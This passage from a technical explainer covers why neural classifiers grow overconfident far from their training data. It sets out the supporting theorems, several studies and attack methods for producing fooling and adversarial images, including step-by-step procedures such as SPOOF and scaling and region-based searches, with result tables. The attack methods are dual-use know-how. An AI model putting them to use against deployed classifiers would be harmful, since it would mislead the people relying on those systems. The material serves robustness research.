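The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the hexagon network, both logits are constant throughout the triangle, at 1.5 and 1, so both rows are (0, 0) and the condition fails. Yet confidence still tends to 100% in every direction, because the triangle is bounded, so no ray ends there. Only the regions in which rays end matter. Even in those regions, two rows can be identical without affecting the limit if neither belongs to the class that ends up with the largest logit.

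Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output were constant anyway, and they note that a violation would affect only points in the region where it occurs. Violations in every region that reaches infinity seem impossible to them unless enforced during training, and how to enforce them is an open question. These are judgements, and the paper does not count identical rows in any trained network.

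For random networks, a violation somewhere is common. Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden (2022), in *Local and Global Topological Complexity Measures of ReLU Neural Network Functions*, study the pieces of input space on which a network with a single output is constant, which they call flat cells. Their result applies here because the difference between two logits is itself the output of such a network, and it is constant on a region exactly when the two classes have identical rows there. They calculate the probability that a random network is "PL Morse", a property that flat regions rule out. With n inputs and one hidden layer of N units, the probability is

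[C(N, n + 1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2^N

This probability is 0 when the layer has no more units than inputs, and at most one half when N ≤ 2n + 1. For deeper networks, the formula gives an upper limit when N is the width of the first layer. A random network with 784 input pixels and a first layer of up to 1,569 units therefore has at least a one-half chance of having a region where its output is constant. In the example, A − B = 2h1 − 2h2 uses only two units on two inputs, so a flat region was unavoidable.

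Such regions can still cover very few directions. If the weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, moving far enough in a given direction switches off all N units of the first layer with probability 1/2^N. That is about 1 in 1,000 for ten units and negligible for 1,024. The theorem's condition may therefore fail in a wide random network even though its conclusion holds in nearly all directions. Training changes the weights, so these probabilities don't apply to trained classifiers. Scaling a trained classifier's inputs tests directly whether its confidence rises.

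### Ties, and changes to a single feature

Even where all rows differ, the largest logits tie along some rays. In the example, the logits are equal at every scale if x1 and x2 are positive and equal. Close to that diagonal, confidence rises slowly with scale. Starting from (0.51, 0.49), it reaches 99.9% only at α = 173. Where both coordinates are positive and h3 is off, the inputs with confidence below 99.9% form a strip in which x1 and x2 differ by less than 3.45. The strip never gets narrower, but its share of the inputs at a given distance from the origin shrinks as that distance grows.

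A theorem about almost every direction may not cover the directions that matter in practice. In a table of patient records, for example, one laboratory value may change while everything else stays the same, which moves the input parallel to one axis. There are only two such directions per feature, so together they have zero volume and the theorem need not apply to any of them. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) therefore prove a separate version for scaling a single feature in *Know Your Limits*. Column d of V holds each class's slope in feature d. If V has no zero entries and no two entries in column d are equal, confidence tends to 100% as the magnitude of feature d grows.

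The condition that V contain no zeros is stricter than this conclusion requires, because it is enough for one class's logit to grow faster than all the others. In the example, V has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) once h3 is off. If we start from (0.6, 0.2) and multiply only x1 by α, the logits become 1.2α and 0.4, and confidence still tends to 100% as α grows.

Ulmer and Cinà looked for violations in a classifier that separates two interlocking crescents of artificial points. About 6.3% of the points they plotted had a V with at least one zero entry, and all of these lay in the same unbounded region. They expect violations mainly where a decision border runs parallel to an axis, since moving along such a border doesn't change the prediction. Their argument also requires features that can vary continuously without limit, so it doesn't cover categories such as a patient's blood group.

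### Smooth activations

A network that isn't piecewise linear has no linear regions for a ray to stay in, but the shape of its activation function far from zero can still determine how the network behaves far along the ray. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that along any ray, a ReLU network approaches a straight line and a network using tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, approaches a constant. They add that the ReLU proof also applies to continuous activations that approach ReLU for large inputs, including Swish, a smooth function similar to GELU.

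Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. For the confidence of a plain feed-forward classifier, the zero-bias shortcut gives an answer. GELU(t) and max(0, t) never differ by more than 0.17, so GELU(αt)/α and max(0, t) differ by at most 0.17/α, which vanishes as α grows. A GELU network's f(αx)/α therefore tends to the same limit, f_0(x), as a ReLU network's with the same weights. If f_0, computed with ReLU, has a single highest logit at x, the GELU classifier's confidence also tends to 100%. If f_0 has a tie, the result depends on the smaller terms, and the two networks may behave differently. The argument doesn't cover transformers, because layer normalisation removes the overall scale of its input.

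The drift that Rocha and colleagues measured on both sides in a GELU network agrees with this. They trained the network, which had one input and 64 hidden units, to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. The 34 units with positive input weights grow to the right, and the 30 with negative input weights grow to the left. Multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight and adding up the products within each group gives the network's slope far to that side. The slope was +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so the output rises in both directions away from the training range. At x = 200 the output was about 1,100, or 200 × 5.50, whereas x² is 40,000.

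Rocha and colleagues repeated the measurement with 15 networks of 4 to 128 units, and the outputs of 14 diverged on both sides. In the other network, all input weights were positive, so the output on the left returned to the output bias. These networks predicted a number and had no softmax, but a classifier's confidence approaches 100% if the gap between two logits grows in this way.

Activations that level off on both sides, such as tanh, keep confidence below a ceiling short of 100%. The last layer of a tanh network combines numbers between −1 and 1, which limits the gap between any two logits over the whole input space. The ceiling can still be very high. If the weights for two classes differ by 0.1 in each of 100 units, the gap can reach 10, which corresponds to 99.995% confidence. Confidence also doesn't have to fall towards 1/K far from the data. It does so in radial basis function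 networks because their units respond only near particular points. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training values went no higher than 9.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) show in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the outputs of tanh and sigmoid networks with one input approach constant values exponentially fast. In their informal summary, they place this convergence at the border of the training data, but their formal result is about inputs that move ever farther beyond it. The constants in the exponential depend on the network's weights, so the result doesn't give one distance at which every network's output becomes nearly flat.

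### How soon a network becomes linear

The theorem on ReLU networks doesn't specify such a distance either. If we replace the 1 in the example's h3 with 1,000, the ray through (0.6, 0.2) enters its final region at α = 1,250 instead of 1.25. The architecture allows any value for this constant, and only training can make one value more likely than another.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu and colleagues study a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with a squared-error loss. They prove that, for a direction v and a step length h, the change in output between tv and (t + h)v tends to a constant times h as t grows. The deviation from this limit is at most of order 1/t. In their experiments, the networks became almost linear just outside the training range, and straight lines fitted to the predictions had an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

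According to slides for *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, this result does not follow from the finite number of linear regions, which implies only that a network eventually becomes linear. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. The number of regions grows without bound as the width tends to infinity, so an argument that relies on a finite number of regions no longer works.

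The theorem by Hein and colleagues holds for all weights and any depth, but it gives no distance. The theorem by Xu and colleagues gives a rate, but it covers only networks trained under its assumptions to predict numbers rather than classes. Classifiers normally train with a different loss, cross-entropy, which continues to fall as the gaps between logits grow, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The 1/t rate is therefore not necessarily the rate at which a classifier becomes certain.

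Extending a straight line is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues also prove that their networks learn a linear target correctly everywhere, given unlimited training examples that cover all directions. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval containing the corner extends the function beyond that interval almost without error. In classification, if two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same size and shape, the logarithm of the true odds between them is a linear function of the input, and near-certainty far from the data is correct for any input that belongs to one of the two classes. The ideal of 1/K assumes that a distant input may belong to neither.

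### Inputs of limited size

The remaining premise, that inputs can grow without limit, does not hold for images, as Hein and colleagues point out. If the brightest pixel of an image has the value m, the image can be scaled by at most 1/m before that pixel exceeds the maximum value of 1, so an image with one fully white pixel cannot be scaled up at all.

Inside the box of valid images, every network has a maximum confidence below 100%, because logits are continuous functions of the input and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a largest value. If we treat the example's two inputs as pixels, the ray through (0.6, 0.2) leaves the box at α = 1.67 with a confidence of 79.1%. The highest confidence anywhere in the box is 88.1%, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the output weights by ten would raise this maximum to almost 100% without moving any border between linear regions. The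 maximum confidence on valid images therefore depends on how large the logit gaps become inside the box.

Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues that found a different trend on realistic data. Across eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers, predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single prediction that ignores the input. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to normalisation layers, which keep internal values bounded, and partly to softmax, whose outputs cannot diverge. Softmax still allows overconfidence far from the data, because the probabilities stay between 0 and 1 even when the logits behind them diverge. The theorem is also about scaling one input without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size.

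## Scaling an image until the classifier is certain

The theorem on far-away confidence also describes an attack. The attacker takes any input x, multiplies all its values by α, and finds the smallest α at which the classifier's confidence passes a threshold, such as 99.9%. The attack uses unbounded regions directly, because as α grows, αx eventually enters one and stays there.

### Finding every border along a ray

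Testing α = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on may miss the smallest α that reaches the threshold, because confidence can rise above the threshold and fall back between two tested values. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every point where a line segment passes from one linear region to another.

The method starts with the endpoints of the segment, Q and R. Suppose a first-layer unit has the value q at Q and r at R, before the ReLU. This value changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it reaches zero q/(q − r) of the way from Q to R. If this fraction is between 0 and 1, the unit switches there. The switching points of all the first-layer units divide the segment into pieces.

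On each piece the first layer is affine, so its outputs also form a straight segment. We can then repeat the calculation for the second layer, with the ends of the new segment in place of Q and R. A point a third of the way along the outputs comes from the point a third of the way along the inputs, so we can easily trace each new border back to the inputs. Once we have done this for every layer, the network is affine on each piece. Max pooling needs a similar step for its own borders.

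With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces is at most of order d^l. This bound can be large, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most units never switch along a given segment. Their program often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. They also show that testing only spaced points can miss a change in the output. ACAS Xu is a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Along one line of approach, its advice was a weak left turn except for one stretch where it was a strong left turn. None of the spaced test points fell in that stretch.

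Sotoudeh and Thakur did not apply their method to scaling, but the extension is short. A ray has only one endpoint, so we choose a distant point on it as the second. We then use the straight-line formulas of the last piece to check whether any unit would reach zero farther out. If none would, the ray is already in its final region. Within a piece, every logit is a straight-line function of α. Class k has at least 99.9% probability where the sum of exp(f_l − f_k) over the other classes l is at most 0.001/0.999. This sum is a convex function of α, so the condition holds on a single interval of the piece or nowhere in it. Checking the pieces in order of increasing α gives the smallest α that meets the condition.

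In the network with seven regions, scaling the point (0.6, 0.2) by α from 0 to 10 traces the segment from (0, 0) to (6, 2). Along it, the third unit's value before the ReLU falls from 1 to −7, so the unit switches off one eighth of the way along, at α = 1.25. The other two units stay on. Checking the linear pieces on either side of α = 1.25 gives the threshold found earlier, α = 8.63.

### Results on noise images

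Hein and colleagues ran the attack on four normally trained networks: a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes). They drew 10,000 images of uniform random noise and, for each one, looked for the smallest α of at least 1 that gave 99.9% confidence. They also tested a version in which they clipped the scaled images, setting every pixel value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still had more than 95% confidence.

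| Training data | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Values above 1 at the median α (arithmetic) | Clipped images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

They report that scaling always eventually produced an overconfident prediction, which is evidence that the theorem's conclusion holds in practice for trained networks. Networks they had trained to have low confidence on noise also became overconfident, in most cases at a larger α.

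The median α varies by a factor of almost 20 across the four networks, and it doesn't match the pattern of their confidence on ordinary noise. On smoothed noise inside the pixel box, the MNIST network had the lowest average confidence, 46.3%, but it needed the least scaling. The SVHN network averaged 72.0% and needed the most. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of noise differ, but it suggests that low confidence on noise of normal brightness is a poor predictor of how soon confidence rises along the ray.

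None of the scaled inputs at these medians is a valid image, since the largest of 784 uniform random values is 0.9987 on average and even slight upscaling pushes it above 1. A typical noise image lies 1/√3 of the box's diagonal from the black image. At the median α, the MNIST inputs are about 0.87 diagonals from black, which is no farther than many valid images, although they lie outside the box. The SVHN inputs are about 16 diagonals from black.

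### What clipping does to the attack

The clipped images are valid, and almost all of them still get high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that the technique can produce overconfident predictions even on valid images. That is correct, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because a clipped image no longer lies on the ray. As α grows, each nonzero pixel increases until it reaches 1, where it stays. Any starting image with no pixel at exactly 0 therefore ends up all white.

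How close the clipped images come to white depends on α. A uniform random value exceeds 1 after scaling with probability 1 − 1/α, and the values that don't exceed 1 are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues don't specify which α they used for each clipped image, so the third column of the table is calculated from the medians. For SVHN, this puts 96% of the values at their maximum. A colour pixel is pure white only if all three of its values are at the maximum, which is the case for about 90% of pixels, so the images are white with scattered coloured specks.

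The 99.9% for SVHN doesn't represent thousands of independent failures, because the images are so alike. It may mostly reflect how the network classifies a white image, and testing a plain white image would show how much of the result depends on brightness alone. The MNIST figure is harder to dismiss because, at α = 1.5, only a third of the pixels are white, and clipped images differ from each other slightly more than unclipped ones do, since clipping at this scale increases the contrast.

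Clipping can also undo the attack. In the example network, scaling the point (0.6, 0.2) by α = 5 gives (3, 1), with a confidence of 98.2%. Clipping moves it to (1, 1), where the logits are equal and confidence is 50%. Along the clipped path, confidence peaks at 79.1% when the first value reaches 1, then falls as the second value rises to 1. Whatever the starting point, confidence after clipping can't exceed 88.1%, the maximum in this network's box.

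### Different images with the same output

Flat directions in a ReLU network allow the opposite error, in which the input changes a lot but the output stays the same. *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) studies pairs of inputs that produce the same activations in some layer. Every later layer then produces the same activations for both, so the label and the confidence are identical.

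An input collides with a target in this way if every unit that is on for the target has exactly the same value for the new input, and every unit that is off stays off. The second condition leaves a lot of freedom, because an inactive unit can have any negative value before the ReLU. Each active unit gives one equation and each inactive unit gives one inequality, so the colliding inputs form a convex polytope. If the layer receives d numbers and N₊ of its units are on, with N₊ < d, the polytope lies in a space of at least d − N₊ dimensions. Li and colleagues describe it as possibly unbounded. For the first hidden layer it is a set of inputs, but for a deeper layer it is a set of activations of the previous layer, some of which may not correspond to any image.

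An unbounded linear region doesn't guarantee an unbounded set of collisions. In the example network, (−1, 2), (0, 2) and all points between them produce the same activations, with only h2 on. Farther left, h3 switches on and the activations change. If we removed h3, all inputs with two negative coordinates would collide with one another, and that set is unbounded.

Li and colleagues find collisions by adjusting an image to make one chosen inactive unit as negative as possible while keeping the active units close to their target values. Each choice of unit leads towards a different corner of the polytope, and weighted averages of the corners should also collide. The collisions are approximate because the active units don't match their targets exactly.

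They tried this on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units and 96.64% accuracy, using an image of a 7 as the target. They started once from the 7 itself and once from another image in the dataset, each time finding five corners of the polytope and drawing 2,000 random averages of them. The network classified every average as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0 to the precision reported, although the images in the second set were clearly not sevens. The corners in each set were about 1.3 apart on average, compared with 10.2 for two arbitrary MNIST images. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the polytope extends to infinity.

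The same method worked on VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, but the differences between corners were hard to see. Li and colleagues then allowed only images assembled from patches of real photographs. Starting from a picture of a church, they matched the activations of a cleaver. The network classified all 2,000 averages as cleavers, with an average confidence of 80.0%, and the corners looked different from one another.

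In *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022) create exact collisions using the null space of a layer's weights, which works with any activation function, not only ReLU. They found that the null space of the first layer has 299 dimensions in AlexNet, 84 in ResNet-50, 576 in the transformer DeiT-Tiny and none in VGG-16.

These numbers refer to the patch that a layer takes as input at one position. DeiT-Tiny's patches have 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 values, and the layer turns each patch into 192 numbers, so there are at least 576 dimensions in which a patch can change without affecting the layer's output. The patches don't overlap, so an attacker could change each one independently. In AlexNet and ResNet-50 they overlap, and a change to the image must lie in the null space at every position to leave the output the same. The counts for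 these two networks therefore overstate how freely an image can change without affecting the output.

### Inputs without an upper limit

Some inputs, such as dates, incomes and distances, have no built-in maximum. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate their method with a small made-up network that takes an applicant's age and income in thousands of dollars. Its loan-approval score is ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3). For a 30-year-old, the score is 2 at an income of $50,000 and 952 at $1 million. The example shows how one ordinary feature can move an input far along a ray, though it doesn't test confidence because the network has no softmax.

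Hoffmann and Klein (2026) examine a medical case in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*. Their networks receive a summary of a brain scan and the time of the scan, and predict one of three stages: normal, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The training data are 942 observations of 242 people from 2005–2008. The test data come from 2016–2022 and 2023–2025 and include only people whom the project had already observed in 2005–2008.

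To apply the theorem, Hoffmann and Klein hold the scan fixed and scale only time. The scan then contributes a constant to each first-layer unit, and they add this constant to the unit's bias. This leaves a ReLU network whose only input is time, and they conclude that its confidence must approach 100%.

Their assumption that no two classes have identical rows isn't enough for this. One class must also have the largest coefficient for the scaled input, which here is time. The same condition applies when Ulmer and Cinà scale a single feature. The example network fails it in one direction. If x2 stays at 0.2 while x1 becomes ever more negative, the final rows are (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes then have the same coefficient for x1, so confidence stays at 59.9%. If one class has the largest coefficient for time, the network gives every person the same label far enough in the future, whatever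 the scan shows.

Hoffmann and Klein also state that the models already reach their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the observed times. They first test this on simulated patients with growing and shrinking brain lesions and ten disease scores. The models learn from a window of just over a year and make predictions for dates up to about four and a half years outside it. Without Bayesian inference, accuracy falls from 78% inside the window to 14% outside, where the expected calibration error is 0.64. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after predictions are grouped by confidence.

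This is severe overconfidence, but average confidence was still well below the limit of 100%. It was at most about 78%, because it can exceed accuracy by no more than the calibration error. Confidence may still have been close to 100% at the most distant test dates, since the average also includes dates just outside the window.

On the real data, they compare a network that uses only the current scan and its date with one that also uses the person's earlier scans and scores. The macro-F1 score in the table is the average of the three classes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

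| Test period | Observations | Macro-F1, current scan only | Calibration error, current scan only | Macro-F1, with history | Calibration error, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | 257 | 48.6% | 0.10 | 50.8% | 0.10 |
| 2016–2022 | 92 | 6.0% | 0.52 | 27.1% | 0.22 |
| 2023–2025 | 11 | 5.6% | 0.55 | 25.9% | 0.28 |

With 11 observations, the published unrounded macro-F1 of 5.56% is possible only if exactly one prediction was correct. Accuracy was therefore 9%, and average confidence was at most about 64%, even though some of these scans came 17 years after the training period. For 2016–2022, the average negative log-likelihood was 1.51. A wrong prediction with 99.9% confidence has a negative log-likelihood of at least 6.9, so no more than about a fifth of the predictions, counting each person equally, can have been wrong with that much confidence. The network was badly overconfident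 on both sets, but it was far from certain when it made most of its errors.

The network with history did much better, but the same argument about time applies to it, and its advantage may be smaller than it looks. A classifier that puts all 92 observations in one class gets a macro-F1 of exactly 27.10% if 63 of them belong there, and 25.93% is the score if 7 out of 11 do. The history may have helped mainly by steering the network towards the most common class.

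The scans also changed along with the time input. Later scans were of older brains with different simulated lesions, so part of the fall in accuracy and calibration may come from unfamiliar scans. A direct test of the scaling argument would keep one person's scan fixed, change only the time input, and record the confidence.

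## Fooling images found by search among valid images

An attacker can also search for high-confidence images within the pixel box, by choosing a class k and looking for a valid image x that makes the probability p_k(x) as large as possible. For a realistic network, p_k has many local peaks, so practical methods find a high peak that may not be the highest. Some methods use only the probabilities that the classifier returns for the images it is given. Others need the gradient, which measures the effect of a small change in each pixel, and computing it normally requires the network's weights.

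### Evolved images

Nguyen and colleagues produced their fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which needs only the classifier's probabilities. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. At every step it picks one of these images at random, changes it and runs the result through the classifier. The new image replaces the current best in every class where it has a higher probability, so an image evolved for one kind of lizard can become the ancestor of images for other lizards.

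The researchers tried two ways of storing an image. In direct encoding, the algorithm stores every pixel value separately and starts from random noise. Each value has a 10% chance of changing at first, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. In indirect encoding, the algorithm stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. A single mutation can alter the whole picture. For instance, applying a bell-shaped function to the horizontal coordinate makes the picture symmetric, and applying a sine function makes it repeat.

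Both encodings quickly fooled a ReLU version of LeNet, a small digit classifier. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding, and the images did not look like digits. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes, was harder to fool with direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. With CPPNs, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on correctly classified real photographs was 86.7%, so a threshold high enough to reject half of the CPPN images would also reject more than half of those photographs.

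Nguyen and colleagues note that a person who did not know the label of a CPPN image would not guess it, but that many of the images contain something typical of the class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) also suggest that people can decipher fooling images. If so, the classifier's error is partly that it treats a few real clues as near-proof. Many of the images repeat one motif, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly. They infer that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to the overall structure of an object.

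If these clues are real features of a class, other networks should respond to them too, and to some extent they do. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved images against one network in each pair. The other network assigned the same label to 64.4% of the images for networks trained on ImageNet and 46.0% for those trained on MNIST, compared with 0.1% and 10% for guessing. Both networks had more than 99% confidence in the same label for only 6.1% and 27.3% of the images. About a fifth of the labels transferred between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures.

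Averaging the outputs of several networks made the search harder but did not stop it. When the search targeted the mean output of three ImageNet networks, 4,000 generations produced images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

The third method in the same study, gradient ascent, uses the network's weights. It starts from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and repeatedly moves all the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, until confidence reaches 99.99%. The resulting images are mostly unrecognisable. Pulling the pixel values slightly towards the average image at every step makes some features of the class visible and lowers average confidence to about 98.6%. The description of the method does not mention clipping, so some of these images may have pixel values outside the valid range.

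Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fooling is possible because a classifier learns only how probable each class is for a given image, not how probable the image itself is. A model that learned both could lower its confidence on improbable images. However, Hein and colleagues later cited two studies in which generative models, which estimate how probable an input is, gave high values to inputs unlike their training data.

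### Random noise as a "rubbish class"

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that so much searching was unnecessary. They used the older term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would not place in any of the categories, and produced such inputs by drawing each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever the network gave any class a probability above 50%.

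| Classifier | Training data | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate sigmoid for each class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

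These inputs are not valid images for the digit classifiers, because only 34% of the values drawn from this distribution lie between 0 and 1, and half are negative. A typical sample is about 28 units from the black image, the same distance as the opposite corner of the MNIST box. The experiment therefore tests inputs at a moderate distance outside the box.

They explain this the same way they explain adversarial examples, but over a larger distance. In a linear classifier, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is (w_k − w_l)·x plus a constant. For this kind of noise, the gap's standard deviation equals the length of w_k − w_l, and doubling the noise doubles it. A distant point is therefore enough to produce high confidence without any search. The results for softmax regression and the radial basis function network fit this account. Softmax regression is linear and made many confident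 errors, while the radial basis function network responds only near particular points and made none.

The account assumes that a deep network behaves roughly like a linear one over the relevant distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this for adversarial examples with their method for finding every border between linear regions along a line. An ordinary image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and a line in the adversarial direction crossed many more borders than one in a random direction. They conclude that this falsifies the assumption. It rules out the strict version, in which both images share a single region. But a looser version, in which logits keep rising roughly in proportion to distance, could still be true, because counting borders doesn't measure how sharply the output bends at each one. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a digit's logits along the adversarial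 direction, the lines had visible corners, but the wrong label stayed the same over a long stretch.

An attacker who uses only noise cannot choose the label. Of the maxout network's errors on digits, 45.3% were fives and none were eights. On CIFAR-10, about half of the errors were frogs, and five of the ten classes never appeared. To reach a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues draw a noise sample, take one gradient step towards that class and start again with fresh noise if the step fails. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt always succeeded for frogs and trucks. It succeeded 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class, so reaching that class would take about four attempts on average. The success rate over all ten classes was 75.3%.

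From this they concluded that evolution was overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet. But the comparison favours their method, which uses gradients and has ten classes to handle instead of a thousand. They also counted 50% confidence as success, whereas the evolved digits reached 99.99%, and their samples did not have to be valid images.

### Adversarial noise

Repeating gradient steps makes an attack more powerful. Hein and colleagues make their adversarial noise by projected gradient ascent, with 200 steps of size 0.0075. Each step moves the noise image in the direction that raises confidence. If a pixel value has moved by more than 0.3 from its starting value, the projection then sets it to the nearest permitted value. At full step size a pixel reaches its limit after 40 steps, so the search has time to change direction.

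Half of the starting images are uniform random noise, and half are training images with their pixels shuffled. Hein and colleagues blur both kinds, so that neighbouring pixels become similar, and then stretch the contrast back to the full range from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect of the search on normally trained networks.

| Training data | Average confidence on noise | Average confidence after the search | AUROC after the search |
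|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.3% | 100.0% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

With an average of 100.0%, there can have been almost no failures, and the starting confidence made no difference to the outcome. All four AUROC values are far below the 50% expected from guessing. Hein and colleagues report no resemblance between the adjusted images and the training classes. They limit the change to 0.3 per pixel but do not mention clipping the images to the pixel box. Without clipping, a white pixel could reach 1.3 and a black one −0.3, so some of the images may be slightly invalid.

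The same technique can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) applied it to the images given to four models that answer questions about pictures. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 and kept the images inside the pixel box. The models' answers stayed the same, but their confidence fell in correct answers and rose in wrong ones.

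### Searching one linear region at a time

Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current point, but in a ReLU network a single pass gives the exact formula for the logits throughout the linear region around that point, along with the region's borders. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, use this information to find adversarial examples. They search for the smallest change to a real image that alters its label, and do not try to maximise confidence.

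Suppose the classifier assigns class c to image x, and its logits in some region Q are Vz + a. For each rival class l, the attack looks for the shortest change δ that satisfies three conditions:

- The rival's logit is at least as high as the original class's, so (V_l − V_c)·(x + δ) + a_l − a_c ≥ 0.
- The changed image x + δ lies in the region Q.
- The changed image lies in the pixel box.

All of these are linear inequalities. If we measure straight-line distance, finding δ is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves exactly.

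The number of regions makes the search difficult. Moving from one region to the next along the decision border doesn't work well, because the best point in a region is typically where several borders meet, and a huge number of regions neighbour that point. Croce and Hein instead choose random points near the best adversarial examples found so far and solve the problem in the region around each point. With their settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image. Large regions are more likely to contain a random point, so the search is more likely to check them.

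On two small digit classifiers, an exact but very slow method found the smallest possible adversarial change for 50 images, and the new region-based attack matched that minimum every time. On 16 of 18 larger fully connected networks, the new attack found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack, a leading gradient-based method, by 1.3% to 9.0% on average. On one of the other two, the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example for 12.2% of the images.

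The same approach could produce fooling images. Within a region, the logarithm of a class's probability is

log p_k = f_k − log[exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

The first term is affine and the subtracted term is convex, so log p_k is concave within a region, and any local maximum there is the region's highest value. Finding the image in one region and the pixel box with the most confidence in class k is therefore a convex problem too. In the example network from the earlier sections, only two regions have area inside the pixel box. Solving the problem for class A in each region gives (1, 0), one of the two points of maximum confidence found earlier. A realistic classifier has too many regions to solve the problem in every one, so an attacker would again have to sample them.

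*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) shows pairs of traffic-sign images that lie in the same linear region but look quite different. Solving a single convex problem can therefore search a substantial set of images.

### Images with only a few coloured pixels

A network's high confidence on evolved images may be less surprising if those images contain real clues to the class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki raise this objection in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (2020) and ask whether an image with no local or global pattern typical of the class can still fool a network. They answer with the sparse fooling image, a single-colour picture with a few pixels altered. A journal published the work in 2023 as *Sparse fooling images*.

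According to Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, that method chooses the pixels by differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm that makes new candidates by combining existing ones. It reaches chosen labels on small datasets but failed on ImageNet. Gupta and colleagues succeeded on ImageNet with a simpler search and more pixels. SPOOF stands for "simple pixel operations for out-of-distribution fooling", and for each target class it works as follows:

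1. Start with a black image.
2. Choose one pixel and one of its three colour channels at random, and set that value to a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Run the new image through the classifier. Keep the change if the target class's probability rises, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 50,000 images have gone through the classifier.

Every image the search tries is valid, and the attacker needs only the network's output probabilities. In the example network, the black image (0, 0) has 50% confidence. If the target is A, changing the first value to 0.7 raises the confidence to 80.2%, so the search keeps the change. Any increase in the second value would lower the probability of A, so that pixel stays black. Repeating this process moves the image towards (1, 0). The resulting images are sparse because a pixel stays black unless changing it raises the target's probability.

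Gupta and colleagues also repeated the two evolutionary attacks from 2015. With the original settings, they obtained medians on AlexNet of 90.81% for CPPNs and 25.89% for direct encoding, close to the published ones. They then limited both attacks to 50,000 queries per class, the same as SPOOF, where a query is one run of the classifier on one image. The two other networks were ResNet-50, a convolutional network with residual connections, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

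| Classifier | Attack with 50,000 queries per class | Median confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 99.15% | 98.72% | 100% |
| AlexNet | Direct encoding | 99.91% | 99.14% | 100% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 81.82% | 97.12% | 100% |
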